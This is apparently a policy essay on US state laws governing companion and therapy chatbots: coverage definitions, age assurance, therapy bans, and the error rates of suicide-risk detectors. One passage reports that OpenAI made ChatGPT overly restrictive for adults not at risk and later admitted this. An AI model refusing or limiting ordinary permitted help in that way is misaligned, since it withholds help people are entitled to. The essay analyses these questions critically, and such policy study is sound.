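A definition based on a product's purpose can be too narrow. It would still have classed ChatGPT as a homework tool after Adam Raine, by his parents' account, had begun to confide in it. The capability test covers ChatGPT but can miss a chatbot with no memory, even though someone who wants to die may use one once, without an account, because it won't remember the conversation. The test also lets an operator avoid the law by switching memory off.

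The broadest definitions avoid these gaps but also cover products that nobody is worried about. How serious that is depends on what the law requires. Requiring a museum's chatbot to recognise a suicidal message and give out a hotline number is a small burden, and occasionally somebody may need the number. Making it check visitors' ages or stop remembering them would be a real burden with almost no benefit. It would make sense to define chatbots broadly for the crisis protocol and narrowly for any requirement that makes the product worse for most users. Legislatures have mostly written one definition per law and used it for every duty.

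Companies have an interest in which products the rules cover. In a September 2026 report for NPR, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) wrote that technology companies were trying to write the safety rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption proposed by a company can still be justified, since the company may well know better than a legislator which of its products could do no harm. But teenagers who confide in a product officially meant for something else are the people most likely to suffer from a bad exemption, and they are not present when the rules are drafted. For each exemption, a legislator could ask the company how many people tell that product they want to die.

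### Reasonable measures or foreseeable harm

Most of the laws require operators to take "reasonable measures" against certain outputs. In Washington, for example, an operator must take such measures to stop a chatbot from generating sexually explicit content for minors. If the chatbot produces a forbidden reply anyway, the operator has not broken the law as long as it took the precautions a careful company would have taken. The weakness of this test is that nobody quite knows what those precautions are until a court rules on them, usually after somebody has been harmed.

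Connecticut's law instead forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues note that the law lists more of these interactions than the other states' laws do, and that the list includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions.

A language model can produce almost any kind of reply at some low rate. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in one of every million conversations with minors, and minors hold five million conversations with it a week. The operator can then foresee five harmful replies a week, however careful it has been. Connecticut's test, read literally, would bar minors from every general-purpose assistant. A court might interpret "foreseeable" more narrowly, as likely enough to plan for, but until one does, the safest course for a company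 is to exclude minors.

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Child advocates preferred the vetoed bill, according to LAist. Newsom objected that it might unintentionally ban minors from using such products at all.

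California has since reached something of a compromise with SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026. The law keeps the "reasonable measures" test but requires a documented risk assessment before the release of each new or substantially modified chatbot, and independent audits of compliance. The audits give some definition to "reasonable" before anybody is hurt. The individual reports submitted to the attorney general are confidential, but from 2028 the attorney general must publish an annual report on them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the law's text.

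### Users of unknown age

Mill's exception for children makes protecting minors the least controversial part of these laws. But chatbot operators usually do not know which users are children. Age assurance means any method of estimating or verifying whether a user is an adult, from analysing a selfie with software to checking a passport. The laws differ considerably in how much age assurance they require.

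SB 243's special duties apply only to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, which gives the operator a reason not to find out. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similarly worded bills in other states. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and an Arizona bill, which the governor later vetoed, protected only "an account holder who is a minor". A critic quoted there calls such provisions a "technical loophole", because a company could be fairly sure that a free user without an account was 14 and still have no extra duties to that user. Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate age by commercially reasonable methods, although Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user will reach features that may generate sexual content.

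California closed its own loophole with SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September as one of 13 bills on children's safety online, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The legislature passed it by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

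Under Adam's Law, an operator can either determine each user's age, mainly from a signal that phones and app stores must send under another California law, or give every user the protections meant for children. By default, those include no memory of past conversations (with some leeway from the age of 16), no push notifications, and limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings for a child. An operator that applies them to everybody cannot lift these limits for an adult until it actually knows that the person is an adult.

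The phone's age signal is convenient and intrudes little on privacy, but it depends on the age entered when the phone was set up. It may well identify a child using a parent's old phone as an adult.

New York's second law is stricter about both age and content. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that a chatbot may not have when it talks to a minor. Some are clearly harmful, such as encouraging suicide or telling a child to keep secrets, but others are part of ordinary conversation. The chatbot may not present anything as its personal opinion, flatter the user, imply that it has a relationship with the user, or ask about the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

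The law defines a covered minor as somebody the operator actually knows is under 18, but an operator can't avoid the restrictions by not finding out a user's age. It may offer the restricted features only if it has also used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so anyone of unknown age gets the child's version. Until the attorney general's detailed rules are in place, an operator can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It has to offer more than one method of proving age, at least one of which either works without a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and it must generally delete the data immediately afterwards. These terms are sensible, because people who are about to disclose suicidal thoughts have good reason not to identify themselves first.

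This law also covers more chatbots than Article 47. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version covered homework tools, coding assistants and accessibility software. The final text has a new label, "covered AI companion", but still applies to any generative system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a general-purpose assistant does not qualify. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, while Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

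One restriction could hinder suicide prevention. The chatbot may not use information about a user's mental health, or other personal matters, that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. If a girl writes on Monday night that she wants to die and comes back on Tuesday asking how to get out of a family dinner, the chatbot has to answer without using what she said on Monday. Article 47 still requires a crisis protocol, and a court might let that duty prevail, but the text of the new law makes no exception for safety. California's law allows a chatbot to keep information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" even when memory is otherwise off.

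The same restriction also applies to adults who have not proved their age. For example, a grieving woman who has a flat to clear would have to explain her situation again the next time she used the chatbot.

### How many adults get the child's version

Age assurance can wrongly treat an adult as a child or a child as an adult. The number of people affected depends on the error rates and on how many users of each age there are. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

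Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its age estimator wrongly flags 10% of adults as minors and misses 5% of minors. The chatbot therefore gives the child's version to 95,000 minors and 90,000 adults, so nearly half the people using that version are adults. Suppose the operator then makes the estimator more cautious because it is worried about the 5,000 minors who were missed.

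| | Ordinary setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adults wrongly flagged | 10% | 20% |
| Minors missed | 5% | 1% |
| Adults in the child's version | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Minors in the adult version | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Adults as a share of the child's version | 49% | 65% |

The cautious setting protects 4,000 more minors and restricts 90,000 more adults, or about 22 adults for each additional minor. On a service with fewer minors, more adults are restricted for each minor protected. If 20,000 of the million users were under 18, even the ordinary setting would put 98,000 adults and 19,000 minors in the child's version.

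Many of the adults could get out by proving their age. If two-thirds did so, the 90,000 would fall to 30,000. Those who remained would probably not be a random sample. They would include people without documents, people who distrust the company, and people in too bad a state that night to photograph their face for an age check. An estimator that judges age from how people write would presumably also make most of its mistakes with 18- and 19-year-olds.

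Whether 22 adults per minor is too many depends on what the child's version takes away. If it only adds an hourly reminder that the chatbot is an AI, hardly any adult has a serious complaint, though such reminders may not do any good. A two-hour daily limit is a much bigger loss for a lonely adult. New York's version removes much of what makes a chatbot worth confiding in, and a company that bans minors altogether locks misclassified adults out until they verify their age. The more a rule withholds from children, the fewer adults it should catch by mistake. This is a reason to keep the child's version reasonably good, in addition to what children themselves are owed.

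### Two companies' decisions

In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November and gradually reduce their daily allowance until then. It also introduced age assurance, without which the ban would have depended on users being honest about their age. Meta has also barred minors from its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

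A ban appeals to a company facing lawsuits because the company does not have to work out what a safe conversation with a 15-year-old looks like. The kind of relationship that Garcia alleged may also be hard to rule out in a product built around role-playing characters. But a ban also takes the chatbot away from every teenager who was using it harmlessly, and some of them will look for another. Adam's Law also encourages bans by exempting operators that do not allow children from most of its duties, including the risk assessments. These operators only have to check ages and publish a description of how they do it. A company that would have built a decent version for teenagers might decide not to because of the cost of compliance.

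OpenAI first restricted all users, then separated them by age. In September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, ChatGPT began switching emotionally sensitive messages to a more cautious model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Many paying users were angry about the change and about not being told of it. The same month, chief executive Sam Altman set out different rules for adults and teenagers. ChatGPT would help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but would not discuss suicide with a teenager, even in fiction. If the company was unsure of a user's age, it would assume they were under 18.

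In October Altman conceded that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He said the company now had better tools and could relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised that verified adults would get more freedom in December, including erotica, under the principle of treating "adult users like adults".

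OpenAI did not allow erotica in December 2025 as planned. In January 2026 it introduced age prediction, which estimates users' ages from how they use their accounts. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can verify their age with a selfie or an ID. In March OpenAI postponed the erotica plan without setting a new date, and in August it released the mode for teenagers that Common Sense Media later tested.

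The press concentrated on erotica, but the company also admitted that restricting everybody had made the product worse for people who were not at risk, even though it had every reason to defend its safeguards. Its approach made adults' freedom depend on age assurance. If a chatbot will discuss suicide openly only with users the company believes are adults, an adult misjudged as a minor has to prove their age to have that conversation. Age checks intrude on privacy, but without them a company that wants to protect children this strictly has to restrict everyone.

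### Federal law

Congress could pass a law that overrides all of these state rules, which is called preemption. Three federal chatbot bills had advanced by August 2026, according to Gluck and Fryc. The KIDS Act, which would require a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human, had passed the House of Representatives. Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act had both cleared committee. At the end of October, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

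President Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. It also threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. As Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains, an executive order does not have the preemptive force of an act of Congress, so the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down. The order also told officials drafting a proposal for federal legislation not to recommend preempting state child safety laws.

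Critics of the state laws want a single national framework because differing requirements are hard to comply with. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) suggests that the states may be reaching a consensus on their own. They are converging on notices and crisis protocols, but much less on which chatbots a law covers and how to treat users of unknown age, where California and New York have recently moved in different directions. A company that doesn't want to run separate versions may apply the strictest state's rules nationwide, and an adult in Texas could then get a chatbot designed for children in New York.

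Most of the crisis protocols apply to users of every age. Because of the exception for child safety, a federal law could preempt them for adults but leave them in place for children. New York's limits on opinions and emotional talk are meant for minors but also apply to adults who have not proved their age. This may make them harder to defend against a First Amendment challenge than a requirement to show a hotline number.

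## Deciding whether a chatbot may offer therapy

Every US state licenses the people who treat mental illness. Psychologists must qualify for a licence and can lose it for bad practice, and legislators wrote those rules for humans. In 2025, Illinois, Nevada and Utah each passed a law on AI therapy, and the three laws reflect quite different views of what is wrong with it.

### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

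Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806), nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. Because that definition could cover much everyday emotional support, the act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy.

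A company cannot satisfy the act by hiring a therapist to supervise its chatbot. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or "detect emotions or mental states". An Illinois clinic therefore could not offer clients a staff-supervised chatbot like the one in the Therabot trial, although that is probably the safest form of chatbot therapy. The ban on detection is even odder because, read literally, it prevents a therapist from using AI to detect that a client has become desperate between sessions, while New York requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts.

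The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), or AB 406, focuses on what companies claim and what they build. Providers may not state or imply that their AI can give professional mental health care, or that any character in it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. The law also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of their counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

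Nevada's self-help exemption covers only advertisements and statements about self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care. The ban on programming has no matching exemption. A company could therefore lawfully advertise a self-help chatbot that leads users through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment for unhelpful patterns of thought, but still break the law by offering it.

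Utah permits therapy chatbots but regulates them under the state legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452. The law covers generative chatbots that hold the kind of confidential conversation a person would have with a therapist. It applies only if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after any gap of seven days, and whenever a user asks. The supplier may not use what people type to target advertising, sell their messages or health information, or share either with third parties. There are a few exceptions for health information, such as when the user's doctor requests it with the user's consent.

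| | Illinois, HB 1806 | Nevada, AB 406 | Utah, HB 452 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | August 2025 | July 2025 | May 2025 |
| Main rule for companies | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | No claim to provide professional care, and no system specifically programmed to provide it | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and limits on the use of data and on advertising |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation | $2,500 per violation, and $5,000 for violating an order |
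| Main exemptions | Religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials | Advertising for self-help products, administrative tools for clinicians | Scripted exercises, tools that only connect users with a human therapist |

Utah's disclosure rule is a form of soft paternalism, since it makes sure that people know what they are confiding in and then leaves the choice to them. The Illinois act is closer to hard paternalism, because an adult who knows that a chatbot is software and still wants therapy from it cannot legally get it from any company that calls the service therapy.

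### Utah's affirmative defence

Utah offers a legal defence to a chatbot supplier that has written a safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it at the time of the alleged violation. This is an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the accusation is true. The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot and how the supplier responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. It must also describe how the supplier tests, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output "poses no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed therapist.

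That is a demanding standard, and it is hard to see how a supplier would show that it had met it, because the supplier would need to know how often human therapists harm their clients. But the supplier only has to file its policy. The law doesn't require the state to approve the policy or check the tests, so the first real examination may come after somebody has complained.

The text of the law limits the defence to actions under two provisions of Utah's professional licensing code. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*, a law firm's guide from 2025, describes it more broadly, as a defence to liability under the chatbot law itself. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) more accurately calls it a shield against the claim that a supplier practised therapy without a licence. Utah can still fine a supplier that sells users' messages, and the defence would not help a company sued for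 negligence by a bereaved family.

This is a sensible trade in principle. A company gets legal certainty about licensing, without which it might stay out of the market, and in return it takes on safety duties that a general-purpose assistant does not have. The weakness is that the state does not have to check whether the chatbot works.

### Which states followed in 2026

Lists of the states that "ban AI therapy" disagree. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) names Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app maker, has no entry for Colorado or Maine and describes Tennessee's law as a rule about advertising. Delaware appears on neither list. Most of the disagreement comes from using "ban" for laws that forbid different things.

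Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont have general bans modelled on the one in Illinois. Maine's governor signed the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 13 April, and it took effect in July. According to the law firm Orrick, it prohibits offering therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides the service, with exceptions for approved research and for interventions authorised by the federal health department or the Medicare agency. The stated purpose of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is to protect people from psychological harm, "including death by suicide". It also exempts research under an ethics board. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI only therapy and tightens data broker rules* reports that it took effect on passage in June. Moen describes Rhode Island's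 law as an almost word-for-word copy of the Illinois structure, in force since 22 June. Digital Health Insights gives January 2027 instead, possibly because it confused the law with the state's companion chatbot law, which starts in 2027.

According to Moen, Tennessee's law forbids anyone to market or present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as capable of doing that job, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The law does not ban the service itself, so a company that stops making the claim can keep offering the same chatbot.

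The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195*, as enacted, has no general prohibition on offering an AI therapy chatbot. It restricts what licensed therapists may do with AI, and it bars everyone from representing that an AI system provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed professional's, or that users' data has the confidentiality of a therapist's office. It also lets a therapist bring a chatbot into a session if therapist, client and chatbot all take part in real time. Summaries get Colorado's law wrong more often than any other state's. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), for example, describes it as prohibiting AI therapy chatbots. The confusion may come from an earlier version of the bill, which did forbid unlicensed offers of psychotherapy, according to Legilist's *HB 1195*.

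In 2026, three states joined Illinois in reserving therapy for licensed professionals, while Tennessee and Colorado chose to regulate claims about chatbots. Several other states also regulate only the claims. Idaho bars chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals (MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*), and Nebraska forbids a chatbot service to represent itself as designed to provide professional mental health care (Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*). California's AB 489, passed in 2025, prohibits AI companies from implying that a licensed professional is behind a chatbot's advice, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

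California Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, September 2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

### The same conversation under another label

Suppose a man in Chicago has been too depressed to work for a month. A company that offered him Therabot as a treatment for depression would break Illinois law, even though Therabot reduced symptoms in a randomised trial. He can instead ask ChatGPT to treat him as a cognitive behavioural therapist would. ChatGPT hasn't been tested in a comparable trial and no clinician monitors the conversation, but OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose assistant and doesn't purport to offer therapy.

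The Illinois act may still apply to OpenAI. A chatbot that talks a user through a grounding exercise is arguably providing a service to improve mental health, and the exemption for "self-help materials and educational resources" fits a book better than a conversation. But Lopopolo reads the act as not covering self-help apps "sold as nothing more than self-help", and a regulator would be reluctant to argue that every general-purpose assistant is an unlicensed clinic. In practice, whether the act is applied to a chatbot will probably depend on how the company labels it.

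In Nevada the same problem could discourage good design. A general-purpose assistant is lawful there partly because nobody "specifically programmed" it to treat people. If its developer hires psychologists, trains the model on their advice and tests it on simulated patients, the assistant starts to look like one built to provide care. A careless developer who skips these steps faces less legal risk. A court may well reject this reading of the law, but a company's lawyers would have to consider it before approving the work.

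The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had responded to the first state bans by blocking users in those states, while others were making no changes until the law became clearer. People in Illinois who downloaded Ash, a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI, got a message asking them to write to their legislators. Earkick, another mental health app, stopped describing its chatbot in therapeutic terms and called it a chatbot for self-care. The new description may make users' expectations more realistic, but it doesn't make the chatbot's replies safer.

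No published study seems to have tracked users who lost access to an app. They may have found a therapist, moved to a general-purpose assistant or gone without, and the bans could be doing good or harm depending on how many did each. Illinois could have learned a lot by asking companies how many users they had cut off and surveying some of those users.

### The arguments for a ban

The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which campaigned for AB 406, complains in *AI regulation in Nevada* that AI platforms offered "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Part of this complaint is about evidence. Most of these products are untested, and someone with severe depression who spends three months on a useless one loses time in which treatment might have worked. The usual reply is that Therabot has been through a trial and that others could follow. This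 is a good objection to the Illinois act, which has no exception for research, so anyone running a trial there would have to argue that its participants are not "the public". It is weaker in Maine and Vermont, where researchers can test a chatbot and come back to the legislature with the results.

Accountability is the stronger point, in my view of the texts' own logic.

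## Detecting a user at risk, and the cost of false alarms

Before a crisis protocol can start, a chatbot service has to recognise that a user may be in danger. A service with millions of users has to use software for this, and the software misses some people who want to die and raises false alarms about some who don't.

### How a classifier reads a conversation

A risk classifier like Claude's typically learns from examples that people have labelled and gives each piece of text a score, say from 0 (no sign of risk) to 1 (near certainty). The company then chooses a threshold, the score at which the system acts.

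Suppose a classifier scores messages for suicide risk and gives "I want to die" 0.97, "I can't do this any more" 0.55 and "this commute is killing me" 0.08. A threshold of 0.9 flags only the first message. Lowering it to 0.5 adds the second, which might come from someone close to suicide or someone about to quit a job. Each lower threshold catches some people the system would have missed and flags others who were never in danger. To reduce both errors at once, the company needs a better classifier.

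One way to build a better detector is to screen messages in two stages. Ash, the therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI, first runs each message through a fast model that errs toward flagging too many. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards the ones that look like false alarms.

It also helps to read more of the conversation. A question about medicines can look ordinary on its own but worrying after what the user wrote an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. In the company's own tests on cases that spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. New York's new limits on memory may forbid these summaries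 for minors, which would be unfortunate because context can also prevent false alarms. For example, a user's questions about suicide are much less alarming if earlier conversations show that the user has spent three weeks drafting a novel about one.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Even if a detector scores very well on both measures, most of its alarms can be false.

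If a chatbot had a million weekly users, OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week would mean 1,500 people. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, rates invented for this example, would flag 1,425 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so about one flag in eight would be correct.

| | First detector | Same detector, lower threshold | Better detector |
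|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99% | 97% | 99.9% |
| People at risk it flags | 1,425 | 1,485 | 1,425 |
| People at risk it misses | 75 | 15 | 75 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 29,955 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 5% | 59% |

Lowering the threshold finds 60 more people at risk but raises almost 20,000 more false alarms, about 333 for each extra person found. If specificity rises to 99.9% with no loss of sensitivity, about six in ten flags are correct, so even a fraction of a percentage point makes a large difference.

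The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested. In a clinic where half the patients were suicidal, the first detector would be right 99% of the time. A company that tests its classifier on conversations, half of them dangerous, will therefore get an impressive figure that is a poor guide to how many of its alarms will be right after release.

Judging single messages rather than users raises the share of flags that are false alarms, because signs of suicidal thoughts are rarer per message than per user. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs. With the first detector's error rates, only about one in 22 flagged messages would actually contain them.

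### The review of Ash

Slingshot has published an unusually detailed check of a detector in real use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), which has six authors, four of them Slingshot employees, examines a random sample of 20,000 conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. An AI judge, a language model instructed to look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, read each conversation four times and flagged 800 in all.

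Ash's classifier had flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the 344 it did not flag and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. Ash had still given crisis resources in its reply in 77 of those 80. The three replies without them all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

The paper reports a miss rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800, so not giving those users a hotline number could not count as a miss. Among the 80 cases that the classifier missed and clinicians confirmed, the rate was 3.75%.

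The 0.38% also leaves out every conversation that the judge failed to flag. To check for these, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. They found risk in six, all of which the judge had flagged and Ash had answered with crisis resources. But with only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash probably fails to respond to risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Since only 1% of the sample contained any risk, a failure rate of 0.5% would mean missing half the people who needed help.

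The data also exclude people who hadn't agreed to share theirs, and don't show what happened to the users afterwards. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, finds the results reassuring, but adds in *Chatbot Safety* that nobody knows whether the judge missed episodes of self-harm or suicide.

A miss rate doesn't include false alarms either. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation to the clinicians, who found nothing in 231 of the 276 they received. They couldn't sustain that workload, so for December the researchers required three flags out of four, and the clinicians found nothing in 33 of 68 conversations. The stricter rule would have had little downside in September, because none of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags was a case that Ash had left without crisis resources.

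At the stricter threshold, 6 of the judge's 11 flags in the random sample were right. The share was this high partly because risk is more common on a therapy chatbot. If the judge kept the same error rates on a service where only 0.15% of conversations contained risk, about 15% of its flags would be right.

### What people say now and what they will do

The judge and the classifier are both used to assess what a user is saying now. Predicting whether that user will die by suicide is a separate task that nobody does well.

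*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviews the evidence from clinical practice. In one analysis of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, 5.5% of those rated high-risk died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The ratings were therefore informative, but about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of all the patients who died by suicide had not been rated high-risk.

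Suicide is even harder to predict over shorter periods, because fewer deaths fall within them. Teismann and colleagues modelled how well such ratings would predict suicide among patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital. They estimated about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day. The one-day estimate is the relevant one for deciding whether to send immediate help to a chatbot user.

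Expressing suicidal thoughts predicts suicide less well than most people would expect. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies that had recorded whether people expressed such thoughts. Outside psychiatric settings, only 22% of people who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, and 0.3% of those who had expressed them died by suicide.

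More data and computing power haven't solved this. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and found the algorithms no better than older questionnaires. In the general population, even an algorithm slightly better than the ones they pooled would be right about only one in every thousand people it flagged. The pooled algorithms mostly used health records. Chat transcripts may contain better signals, since people tell chatbots things they don't tell doctors, but that remains to be shown. Chatbots also usually lack information about past suicide attempts or self-harm, the best single predictor according to Saltz and Leibowicz.

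Critics of prediction in medicine object that acting on a prediction intrudes on many patients who would never have died by suicide, and that a low score gives false reassurance about the rest. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* sets out both objections before defending predictive models. In line with these objections, England's clinical guideline on self-harm tells clinicians not to sort people into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

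A chatbot should still respond when someone says they want to die. Teismann and colleagues describe an alternative to prediction, in which clinicians assess how severe a person's suicidal thoughts are now and respond to that. They compare this to the way doctors investigate chest pain without first predicting a heart attack. A chatbot can do the same, because a user in despair deserves a decent reply whether or not they would ever have attempted suicide. Prediction is necessary only when the sole justification for a measure is that it will prevent an imminent death.

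Chatbots need to measure the severity of a user's risk to respond to it appropriately, and the standard tools do this badly. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, had a psychiatrist grade 516 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people on four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or immediate danger. They then tested the moderation services that AI companies sell to developers, scoring them from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI's service scored 0.86 at separating the upper two levels from the lower two, but only 0.40 at telling all four apart, and it put far too many posts in the most severe level. A general language model scored 0.56 on the four-level task when its instructions included the psychiatrist's own definitions, which probably helped because the same psychiatrist had labelled the posts. Every post came from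 a crisis forum, so the study can't show how the tools behave in ordinary conversation. Still, a company that relied on the service's top level would treat many people with passive ideation as emergencies.

### What detectors misread

Much of what people write about death isn't about their own wish to die. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), which describes a research classifier, lists quotation, sarcasm, fiction and talk about somebody else as complications. Some systems try to separate these cases before judging risk. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025), a language model answers separate questions about each text, including whether it shows credible intent and whether the wording is exaggerated. In the paper's example, the model correctly dismisses an exaggerated complaint about homework.

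Dark jokes are harder to assess, because a joke about suicide may be just a joke or the only way someone has found to raise the subject. *FigSIM* (2026), a collection of suicide memes labeled for irony, puns and metaphors, reports that even the best models tested mistook some harmless memes for signs of risk and missed signs of risk in others.

Anthropic deliberately has Claude's classifier flag stories centred on suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, and its crisis protocol also covers users who want to help somebody else in distress. A banner shown to a novelist is therefore not necessarily an error. Some people disclose their own distress through a character, and the other writers only see a box on the screen. Flagging fiction would be hard to defend if the flag locked the account.

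People who are grieving or describing past events may use the same words as a person in danger. "I just want to be with her" can express a widower's ordinary sadness or suicidal intent. Somebody describing an attempt they survived ten years ago will use most of the vocabulary of a current crisis. On OpenAI's community forum, in *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, one user complains that hotline messages interrupt clearly autobiographical conversations and increase their distress and anger. They ask for a way to turn the messages off and a way to report a misfire. This account is direct evidence that a false alarm can hurt the person who receives it. Forum complaints can't be used to estimate how often this happens, though, because users who found the hotline number useful or ignored it have little reason to post.

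False alarms may be more common for speakers of some dialects. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion-detection software on tweets from the Los Angeles area. One popular model wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets in General American English and 60% of those in African American Vernacular English, as judged by annotators who speak the latter. Anger isn't suicidal intent, so these figures don't apply to suicide detection. But a suicide classifier trained mainly on one group's writing could have a similar bias, and its overall accuracy wouldn't show it.

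Evidence on languages other than English is thin, and Saltz and Leibowicz's primer concentrates on English. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) presents what its authors believe is the first suicide-risk classifier for helpline calls in Levantine Arabic. The classifier's performance varied a lot with the underlying model and the definition of risk. A company that offers its chatbot worldwide may not know how many Arabic speakers in danger it misses.

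People also hide what they mean. One Ash user made up a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but the conversational model linked the symbols to their earlier meanings and gave crisis resources. This is a good reason to use two systems that can fail separately.

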